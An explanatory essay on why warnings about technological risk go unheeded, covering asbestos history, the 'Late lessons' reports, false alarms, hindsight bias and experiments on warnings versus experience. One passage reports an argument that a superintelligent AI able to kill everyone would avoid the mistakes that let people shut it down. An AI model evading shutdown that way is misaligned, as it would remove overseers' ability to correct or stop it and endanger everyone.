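# Why People Ignore Known Warnings About Technological Risk Until Harm Occurs

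## What does the comparison with a child and a hot stove claim?

People often compare societies facing technological risks to a small child near a hot stove. A parent tells the child that the stove is hot, but the child touches it anyway, burns a finger, and does not touch it again. On this view, warnings about a technology also have little effect on societies, which act once they have been hurt. After a disaster, it often turns out that someone had pointed out the danger beforehand. An engineer had written a memo or a doctor had published a case, but the company or government responsible changed course only after people had died.

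The comparison combines the claims that people received a correct warning, that they could have acted on it but did not, that harm then changed their behaviour when the warning had not, and that the harm was small enough for them to survive and act differently. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. People who use the comparison mostly mean that harm changed behaviour when warnings had not. They tend not to notice that it also assumes the harm is small, though for some technologies the whole dispute is about how large the harm would be.

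Nobody seems to have documented who first applied the hot stove comparison to technology or to AI, so it is probably a common saying. Writers on AI have used similar comparisons. Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, chose Pandora, who opened the box out of curiosity although Zeus had told her never to. Mind Matters' *If AI Is Like Fire, Let's Not Get Left With Its Ashes* (2022) reports that two Georgetown University researchers, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, compare AI to the invention of fire, with great benefits and great risks that nobody can avoid. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the safety engineer's line that "regulation is written in blood", and rejects the hope that a disaster will persuade people by itself. The stove comparison assumes the least harm of these, because the child recovers from the burn and can avoid the next one,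 whereas opening Pandora's box once does permanent damage.

People also make this claim without the comparison to a child and a hot stove. Female Invest's *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a repost of a Financial Times column, argues that whenever a technology changes the world, people take ages to spot the downsides and even longer to attempt regulation. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, describes a widespread assumption that governments will do nothing about large-scale risk from AI until there is a "warning shot". This is an incident short of the full catastrophe that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. People have in mind events on the scale of Chernobyl or 9/11. The essay disputes this assumption, partly because its writer has watched concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026, without such an event.

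### Warnings, false alarms and near misses

A warning is a statement or signal, available before the harm, that a named hazard could cause it. Because the hazard must be named, a scientific discovery alone may not count as a warning. The Financial Times column uses carbon dioxide as its example of slowness, and goes back to the American scientist Eunice Newton Foote, who found in 1856 that the gas warms strongly in sunlight. Her discovery became the basis of a warning only when other people connected it with burning coal.

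A foreseeable hazard is a danger that informed people could identify beforehand, even if they could not give its date or exact form. A hazard can be foreseeable even if nobody warned of it, and then there was no warning to ignore. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) draws on research into cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and reports that the literature tends to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it, probably explains part of this.

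A missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist or was far smaller than claimed. The two can look identical at the time, and a false alarm affects how people receive the next warning. Meyer notes that when the coronavirus reached Europe in 2020, many people still remembered the accusations that Britain had overreacted to the 2009 swine flu, which turned out much milder than expected. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar problem in which people rightly dismiss an alarm that somebody raises too early, and the alarm is then hard to raise again.

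Warnings that worked are the hardest to count because, when people act on a warning and prevent the harm, it afterwards looks a lot like a false alarm. Meyer gives the example of preventive action against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001. Anyone who looks only at cases where harm occurred will miss such successes and conclude that warnings never work.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. For example, a toddler touches a hotplate that a parent happened to switch off an hour earlier. The child isn't burned and may take the warning less seriously afterward.

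### Four ways to ignore a warning

"They ignored the warning" can describe four different failures. The people in charge may never have heard it. Or they may have heard it but not believed it, believed it but ranked it below other aims, or acted on it too late to prevent the damage.

Researchers in separate fields have arrived at roughly this division. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings about war, ask why officials accept some warnings and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. In management research, according to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman divide the response to a threat into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. They call what happens when the response fails a "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives their definition as a problem that at least some people know about, that is getting worse and will probably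 explode into a crisis eventually, and that decision-makers have either not prioritised or not answered fast enough.

Meyer gives examples of most of these failures from the pandemic and earlier conflicts. Warnings can go unheard because, while they are rare for experts, senior officials get them from every direction, usually with a request for money. Some people take personal risks to be heard. Mukesh Kapila risked his career in 2004 by warning about Darfur on BBC Radio 4. Officials may also hear a warning but not believe it. According to a New York Times investigation that Meyer cites, American officials discounted at least some early coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias about China. Britain's delay had a different cause. Officials there did not examine a lockdown in depth early on because the lockdowns in China and Italy at first seemed inconceivable as domestic policy.

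Of the ways people fail to act on a warning, giving it too low a priority looks least like stupidity. Preventing a predictable surprise tends to require a large investment now for a benefit that comes only later, and an official who fully believes the warning still has other needs to fund from the same budget.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A louder warning helps someone who has not heard, but not an official who heard and had other priorities, and it may make a sceptical listener more sceptical. The person giving the warning can also be partly at fault. Meyer found many warnings vague or hedged, and mentions the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as one of many experts who are satisfied if officials have "heard and understood" them, which leaves it to someone else to accept the warning, prioritise it and act on it. Another British professor, Jonathan Ball, reflected afterwards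 that scientists should perhaps have gone on the news and told people to be petrified, but at the time none of them thought this would be constructive.

The child's failure is arguably none of these four. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how the public responds when a nuclear power plant is in trouble, and its sequence has more steps. According to Campaign Strategy Newsletter's summary in *Climate Change, Warnings And The Car Alarm Problem* (2009), people hear a warning, perceive it, understand it, believe it and then personalise it, which means deciding that it concerns them. A toddler gets stuck at understanding. In its advice to Australian parents about traffic, NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Keeping toddlers safe* says that toddlers may begin to remember rules but cannot understand them, however often they hear them.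 A ministry that receives a report on a dangerous material does not have this problem. If it fails to act, it does so for reasons a two-year-old does not have, such as cost, rivalry or distrust of the messenger.

Mileti and Peek also give reason to doubt the strong form of the claim, that people learn only from pain. They cite significant evidence that people do take protective action after a warning, depending on what it contains and how it reaches them. Evacuation notices are an easy case, though, because the danger is hours away and the instruction is plain. Forecasts about a technology rarely concern a danger that close or include a plain instruction.

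### Why a burn is such an easy lesson

A stove burn is unusually easy to learn from because it comes at once, nearly every time, and nobody doubts that the stove caused it. The burn is small and survivable, and the child who touched the stove is the one who feels the pain.

Most technological harms lack at least one of these features. The table compares the stove with asbestos (a mineral once common in insulation, whose fibres cause cancer), a design fault in an airliner, and a harm that nobody survives.

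| | Hot stove | Asbestos | Aircraft design fault | Harm nobody survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the harm comes | At once | Decades after exposure | At a crash, perhaps years after the design | Unknown beforehand |
| How likely it is | Near-certain at each touch | Only some exposed people fall ill | Rare: most flights land safely | Disputed, with no past cases to count |
| Whether the cause is plain | Yes | Often hard to show for one patient, who may also have smoked | Usually, after a long investigation | Nobody remains to find out |
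| Size of the harm | A blister | Serious and often fatal illness | Possibly everyone aboard | Everyone |
| Who can use the lesson | The child | Other workers, employers, governments | Manufacturers, airlines, regulators | Nobody |
| Who bears the harm | The one who touched | Mostly workers and their families | Passengers and crew | Everyone, including people with no say |

With asbestos, the trouble is mostly that illness, unlike a burn, appears long after exposure. By the time the first people fall ill, a generation has already been exposed, and ending the exposure does not help those whose illness has yet to show.

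The aircraft fault is a different and in some ways more hopeful case. A crash is sudden and visible, and investigators can usually trace its cause. But the people who learn from it were not on board. An engineer who changes a design after reading an accident report is responding to a written account of harm to other people, which is closer to heeding a warning than to touching a stove. The Macedonian case was similar, since its lessons came from the war in neighboring Kosovo. The comparison treats a society as one person, so it hides how much of a society's learning is second-hand. It also hides the fact that people who profit from taking a risk may never suffer the harm it causes.

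The last column covers harms that leave no chance to learn from them. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, places superintelligent AI there, arguing that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to shut it down. It recommends reacting to the warnings already available instead of waiting for a clearer one. Many people dispute that AI belongs in this column. But "they will learn when it burns them" cannot be true of anything that does belong there, even if it describes children well.

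Even when conditions for learning are ideal, a person can learn the wrong lesson from a burn. Someone who then avoids all stoves never finds out which ones were cold. Learning theorists call this bias the hot stove effect.

### What happens with real toddlers

The comparison leaves out what parents do about stoves. Morrongiello, Ondejko and Littlejohn (2004), in *Understanding Toddlers' In-Home Injuries*, studied toddlers' injuries at home over three months, using questionnaires, injury diaries, and telephone and home interviews. They sorted what parents did to prevent injuries in each room into three types: changing the environment, by removing hazards or fitting devices that block access; changing their own behaviour, chiefly by supervising more; and teaching the child rules and prohibitions.

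Changes to the home and to the parents' behaviour, alone or together, reduced injuries significantly. Emphasizing teaching never reduced the risk and often raised it. Parents commonly move from guarding to teaching when a child is between two and three, and the researchers concluded that doing so too early clearly makes injury more likely. Parents may relax a little once they have taught the rule, but the causation could also run the other way, since a child who gets into everything will hear more rules. The study recorded what families chose to do, so it cannot fully separate these explanations.

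The evidence on supervision is mixed. *Risk factors of in-home unintentional injuries among 0-6-year-old children*, a survey in the Chinese city of Changsha, found no significant effect of parental supervision on injuries among the younger children. Its researchers suspect that parents of small children overestimate how well their supervision works. They also suggest that the effect of supervision was clearer at ages four to six because earlier injuries had reminded parents to supervise, which would mean that the adults, too, learned from harm.

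The case for barriers is stronger, partly because barriers hardly depend on anybody's behaviour. *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years* calls separation from the hazard conceptually the most effective prevention, because children do not burn themselves on hot objects they cannot reach. *Prevention of Unintentional Childhood Injuries* makes the same point with airbags, which, unlike seatbelts, protect people without having to be buckled. It adds that most parents cannot name specific prevention strategies and think that "being careful" is enough.

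Many parents believe, up to a point, that children learn caution by getting hurt. In *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home*, a British interview study, changes to the home were the most common precaution, but some parents favoured controlled risk and said that a near miss or past injury made a child avoid the danger. Farm and ranch parents in *Parent perspectives on the benefits and risks of child-livestock interactions* expected some injuries and thought exposure made children safer; one mother described the "healthy fear" her son had gained around cattle. These findings are parents' beliefs rather than injury counts, and they concern exposure that an adult has limited in advance.

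Children also have evidence of their own. *Voices from the Ground*, a study of focus groups in low-income settings, quotes a participant on the child who hears "don't touch that socket" and touches it as soon as the adult has gone, because he sees his father touch it every day. The child is weighing the warning against the many times he has seen the socket touched without harm, and on that evidence his conclusion is not foolish.

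Warning a toddler about a hot stove leaves prevention to the person in the house least able to manage it. Warnings to adults can work in a similar way. University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* observes that a warning transfers some responsibility to recipients who may never have asked for it, and who may come to see the warning as a way of deflecting blame. An adult who already knows that stoves burn can protect the child by putting up a guard, but a new technology has no equivalent of that adult. A regulator can restrict a hazard, but must first hear the warning, believe it and rank it above other business, often without having seen anyone harmed.

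## How often are warnings about technology right, and how often are they ignored?

Testing the claim that people ignore warnings until harm occurs requires knowing how often they do so, and a count of disasters is not enough to establish that. A warning can be right or wrong, and the people who receive it can act in time or fail to, which gives four combinations.

| | People acted in time | People did not act in time |
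| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning right | Harm prevented or reduced, often with little left to see | Missed warning, such as asbestos |
| Warning wrong | False alarm that led to needless action, such as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 | False alarm that no government acted on, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer |

The claim concerns the top row. If M is the number of missed warnings and H is the number of correct warnings that people heeded in time, then people miss correct warnings at a rate of M / (M + H). A book about twenty disasters that somebody foresaw gives M = 20 but leaves H unknown, so readers can't calculate the rate from it. The rate would be one half if H were also 20, and one in ten if H were 180.

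The bottom row matters because an official who receives a warning does not know which row it belongs in. If nine in ten warnings of some kind are wrong, it may be sensible to set most of them aside, even though ignoring the one that was right will look damning at a later inquiry.

Lists of disasters include only warnings that were right and ignored, because people compile them by starting from a harm and searching backwards for someone who predicted it. With enough memos and journal articles to search, they can nearly always find someone. Heeded warnings, like the one about Macedonia, leave much less to write about, and people still argue over whether the year-2000 computer bug was ever dangerous. Hardly anyone keeps a list of wrong warnings that people ignored.

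### The "Late lessons" reports

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers fourteen hazards, including X-rays, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency asked an expert on each hazard to identify the first credible scientific warning, what regulators then did or failed to do, and the consequences.

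A second volume followed in 2013. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editors chose its topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health co-founded by Irving Selikoff, who did much to document asbestos disease. The editors approached only authors who had already studied their case extensively. This helps make the histories accurate, but the cases are unlikely to be representative, because someone who has spent years studying a suspected hazard has usually done so because it proved to be real.

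The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most of the cases in both volumes, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its *More or less precaution?* counts five of 34 case studies as examples of precaution, including France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a toxic ship paint, and the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. These figures do not amount to a 15 per cent success rate, because the editors did not choose the cases at random and the other 29 are not all missed warnings. They include mobile phones and nanotechnology, where the danger was still in dispute.

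Three further cases fit the hot stove comparison rather well. Regulators acted quickly on DES (a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (the raw material of PVC) and the pesticide DBCP, but only once people had been hurt. Four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts were enough to make them act.

Elsewhere the agency describes the delay between warning and action as "decades-long". Governments took more than forty years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to act on what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer, while research and argument continued. Action on leaded petrol took about as long. People remember these cases for their delays, so they may not be typical.

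The delay between warning and action can be measured more systematically for medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first reported harm and the first withdrawal, and the middle half of cases fell between one and fifteen years. The interval did not consistently shorten over the decades. Medicines are a favourable case because doctors can report side effects to a regulator that can withdraw the drug. The study covers only drugs that were withdrawn, so it omits correct warnings that nobody acted on and reports that proved wrong.

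### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* deals mainly with Britain. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that plainly endangered workers' health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. The reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, who neither refuted nor acted on them.

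In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked whether the nine workmates had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

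By about 1911, the British Factory Department had enough evidence of harm from asbestos dust to press for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. Two inquiries over the next few years, the second in 1917, found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, however, American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers.

Britain regulated asbestos dust only after two government inspectors had counted the sick workers. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, studied 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them. Nobody with less than four years in the job had it, but 66 per cent of those with twenty years or more did. The true figures were probably worse, because the study left out people who had already quit through ill health. The report also described ways to suppress the dust.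 In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos rules, which covered dust control, medical checks and compensation. They applied only to parts of manufacturing and left out riskier work such as fitting insulation, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

Deane's warning about lung damage from dust therefore went 33 years without even a partial response. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared later, during the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany began compensating workers for it in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The factory's owner, Turner Brothers, had asked him to do the study, but the company's directors then tried to suppress it.

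In 1960, J. C. Wagner, a pathologist in South Africa, and his colleagues described 47 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes around the lungs and abdominal organs that is very rare in people who haven't been exposed to asbestos. They traced all but two of the cases to earlier contact with asbestos, and some of the patients had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about forty years to appear. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

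Britain took another 35 years to ban asbestos. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued in 1967 that outlawing it in all circumstances would be "ludicrous" because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. In 1969, regulators set a limit for factory dust without considering cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later linked that limit to asbestosis in one worker in ten. An official inquiry recommended tighter controls in 1979. The government introduced them after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in a Yorkshire factory. A ban on all forms of asbestos took effect in 1999.

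By the mid-1990s asbestos cancers were killing an estimated 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was rising. Projections from the end of that decade put deaths across the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 over the following 35 years. According to a Dutch estimate of the harm done by the later part of the delay, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands.

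Indifference does not explain all of this. The disease appears so long after exposure that evidence of harm always reflects the dust levels of decades earlier, and at every stage somebody could say, as Murray did in 1906, that conditions had since improved. Gee and Greenberg call this delay the "latency lacuna". Survivors also gave a misleading impression. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy old colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, overlooking those who had died. Deane had described this error in 1898.

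The length of the delay depends on which events one measures between. The first rules came 33 years after Deane's report, and the ban came 39 years after Wagner's paper and 101 years after Deane's report. The last figure is the most striking but also the least fair, because Deane's report of harmful dust had not yet made the case for a ban. Gee and Greenberg make a good point in reply, that strict dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many cancers that nobody yet knew about.

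The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* finds a similar pattern with lead, radiation and industrial chemicals called PCBs, where the harm was broader than the first warnings stated and occurred at lower doses. Some of this pattern must come from how the cases were selected, because a hazard that turned out milder than feared was unlikely to get a chapter.

### Were the false alarms false?

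The 2001 volume's editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The 2013 volume fills this gap with Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

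Researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books. Four of the 88 counted as genuine false alarms, meaning that a government had regulated because it suspected a risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist.

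| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

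The other three genuine cases were the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu that never spread, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than it had in 1970. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives.

The count of four in 88 is right, but comparing it with the number of missed warnings shows little about how common either error is, because the two sets were collected so differently. Editors went looking for missed warnings, while the false alarms came from critics' complaints and then had to pass a strict test.

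The test also leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by a false alarm. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but Hansen and Tickner place it among the eleven alarms that led to no government regulation. Parents still acted on it, and British vaccination rates fell. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, such as high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. However, an official American assessment found that most forests were not known to have been damaged. If the original warning was of widespread forest death, it was at least partly a false alarm.

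Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, attacks the criteria more directly. He argues that the reviewers called highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' cautious upper-bound assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these can lead reviewers to classify a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, a group hostile to the agency's approach, adds in a commentary published by Cambridge Network that "high confidence" is the reviewers' subjective judgement. It also objects to calling the evidence on genetically modified crops unsettled.

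This objection has some force, because hardly anything can be proved harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic". If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to involve harmless things that governments had regulated, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent. The reviewers accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

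People evidently call warnings false alarms far too readily. The critics who listed supposed false alarms wanted to show that regulators overreact, so their lists should have been full of clear examples. Yet they included second-hand smoke and lung cancer, damage to the ozone layer, and asbestos in schools.

A better sample would start from the warnings themselves. Allan Mazur, a researcher at Syracuse University, came closer to this in a book described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed, and judged each with about thirty years of further knowledge. They ranged from thalidomide and asbestos to the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* Mazur found that warnings from scientists working conventionally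 at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. But his verdicts are open to dispute too. Hansen and Tickner examined two alleged false alarms from his book, mercury in fish and MSG, and classified both as real risks.

### Judging a warning after the accident

People who review past warnings know what happened, and this makes the outcome seem more likely than it would have seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The effect also appeared when the stated result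 was false. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those told no result.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still too high. The first volume of the "Late lessons" histories was supposed to judge decisions by the spirit of the times and avoid hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That was a good instruction, but Fischhoff's result suggests that people cannot fully follow it. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* concedes that nobody could have foreseen some of the harm.

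Courts and accident inquiries have the same difficulty. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Another group saw matching evidence, presented as a trial held after a flood, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Advice on resisting hindsight made no significant difference.

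Investigators also see a biased sample of warnings, which would be a problem even if their judgement were perfect. They request the documents about the part that failed and find the memo that warned of the failure, but they rarely ask how many equally worried memos the same engineers wrote that year about parts that never failed. If there were four hundred, the memo was much harder to pick out than it appears in the inquiry's report, and the managers are less to blame for missing it than if there were only two.

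Hindsight can also make a reasonable precaution look foolish. Hansen and Tickner say it still isn't obvious that the decision to run the 1976 swine flu campaign was wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people might have died.

Old warnings can be much easier to recognise than new ones, as an example from the asbestos record shows. In 1932, a freelance investigator named Tage reported cancers in asbestos workers to the Trades Union Congress. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories in Britain, advised the unions that they could be "quit of" Tage for a small fee. Yet in his book *Industrial Maladies*, published in 1934 after his death, Legge judged that, "in the light of present knowledge", Britain had badly missed its opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease.

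### The missing rate

Nobody has measured how often people fail to act on correct warnings about technology. The histories show that it has happened many times, that delays of thirty or forty years are not extreme outliers, and that one failure can kill hundreds of thousands of people. But we can't tell from them whether this is the usual response, because nobody has counted the correct warnings that people acted on.

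To measure the rate, researchers would have to collect every warning that some authority received in a given year, before anyone knew which were right, and follow them all for several decades. Mazur's list rightly starts from warnings, but it includes only those that became public controversies, which are probably the hardest to ignore. Drug regulators may be best placed to do such a study because they keep files of reported side effects.

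Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as one warning. Deane, Murray, the French inspector, Doll, Wagner and many others warned about asbestos, which is one failure if we count hazards but dozens if we count warnings. People repeat a warning mostly when nobody acts on it, so counting warnings will always make societies look less responsive than counting hazards would.

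## Why does a warning weigh less than an experience?

People who hear a correct warning about a technology have often used it for years without harm. Psychologists distinguish between choices based on these two kinds of evidence. In a decision from description, a person has been told the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, a person knows only the outcomes of earlier choices.

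*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up learn that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows these figures too, but also remembers vaccinating many children, probably none of whom had a seizure. Parent and doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though both have read the numbers correctly. In this example the doctor's experience is the better guide, so experience does not always mislead people about risk.

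### What fifty safe uses can tell anyone

A warning weighs less than an experience partly because many people use a risky device without seeing any harm. If each use carries a 1 per cent chance of harm, independently of earlier uses, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is 0.99ⁿ. After fifty uses, about 61 per cent of users will have seen no harm. If the harm is rarer, that share is even higher.

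| Uses per person | No harm seen, at 1% risk per use | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% | 95% |

If 1,000 people each use the device with the 1 per cent risk fifty times, about 605 will see no harm, 306 will see it once, and 89 will see it more than once. No one's own record will match the true rate, because even one harm in fifty uses is a rate of 2 per cent. If they compared their experiences, most would honestly say that the warning was exaggerated.

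Anyone who pools the thousand records will find about 500 harms in 50,000 uses and estimate the risk correctly. Insurers routinely pool records, which may partly explain why some refused to cover asbestos workers well before Britain regulated the dust. But pooling works only once the harm has had time to appear, which took decades with asbestos.

### Reading the odds or finding them out

Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice that counted. In each group, 25 students faced each of the six problems.

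One of the problems resembles a decision about paying for a precaution. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, because the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Twelve of the button-pressers had seen the big loss less often than its probability implied, and all twelve gambled, as did six of the other thirteen.

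Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after only 15 presses in total, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. They also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. This emphasis on recent results makes rare events count for less even in a long record, because a rare event has seldom happened recently.

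The students who read the odds made the opposite error. They chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than stated, which is what Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, the standard account of such choices, predicts. So when people have only a description of a danger to go on, they give it too much weight, if anything. This may help explain why some false alarms convince so many people who have no experience of the supposed danger.

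One objection is that the gap has little to do with psychology. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount Fox and Hadar's suggestion that the gap comes from sampling error, because people who take only a few samples will usually see too few rare events. If sampling error fully explained the gap, people would be treating their evidence sensibly and would only need more of it.

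*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another, well below the 36 points in the 2004 experiment. When people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap nearly vanished on the first measure. Choices about technology are often between two gambles, because doing without a hazardous product can have dangers of its own, as *The Lancet* argued about asbestos in 1967.

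Wulff and colleagues call small samples the largest cause of the gap. When people could choose when to stop, they typically drew 20 times, and in 36 per cent of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. However, small samples can't be the only cause. In experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Subtracting 14.8 from 20 doesn't give the share due to small samples, because the averages come from different experiments and some of the methods also affected choices in other ways. A gap also remained across the 3,681 trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates.

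People who had never seen one of the possible outcomes chose the option that had paid better in their own draws 89 per cent of the time. People who read the odds chose the option with the better average only 55 per cent of the time. So the first group closely followed the evidence they had, but it was missing an outcome.

### The same warning, fifty rounds later

The button-pressers in these experiments had no warning. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested what happens when people have both a warning and safe experience, and whether the order matters.

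An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion whether the warning came before or after the safe rounds. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a button is dangerous equal the prior odds multiplied by one factor for the warning and another for the safe rounds, and the order of multiplication does not affect the result. If a dangerous button causes a loss once in 1,000 presses, fifty safe rounds should also lower the odds of danger by only about 5 per cent, because such a button produces fifty safe rounds with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, while a harmless button always does.

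In the first experiment, 62 participants chose between two buttons a hundred times. The safe button always paid 10 cents, while the risky one paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Half read a warning with the exact odds before they started, and the others read it after fifty rounds, with a note that the risk had existed from the beginning. Before the warning, the group warned late chose the risky button 84 per cent of the time. In the second half, when everyone had been through fifty rounds and knew the odds, they still chose it 19 per cent more often than the group warned at the start. That difference was too uncertain to prove much by itself.

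The early group had pressed the safe button more and so had seen fewer of the 13-cent payments, which might also explain the effect. In the second experiment, 67 new participants saw what both buttons would have paid in every round, so the two groups had the same information. The effect was larger than in the first experiment. After the halfway point, the late group chose the risky button in 80 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent in the early group.

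The researchers had left out the few people who saw the $15 loss, which could have skewed the comparison. The third experiment, with 46 participants, avoided leaving anyone out by imposing any loss only at the end. The figures were 71 and 46 per cent. This version is the closest to the asbestos case, because the risky button paid well every time and participants could not discover the harm by pressing it.

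People tended to repeat what they had just been doing, but this habit accounted for only 10 to 30 per cent of the difference between the groups. Barron and colleagues attribute the rest to the greater weight people gave to a warning at the start.

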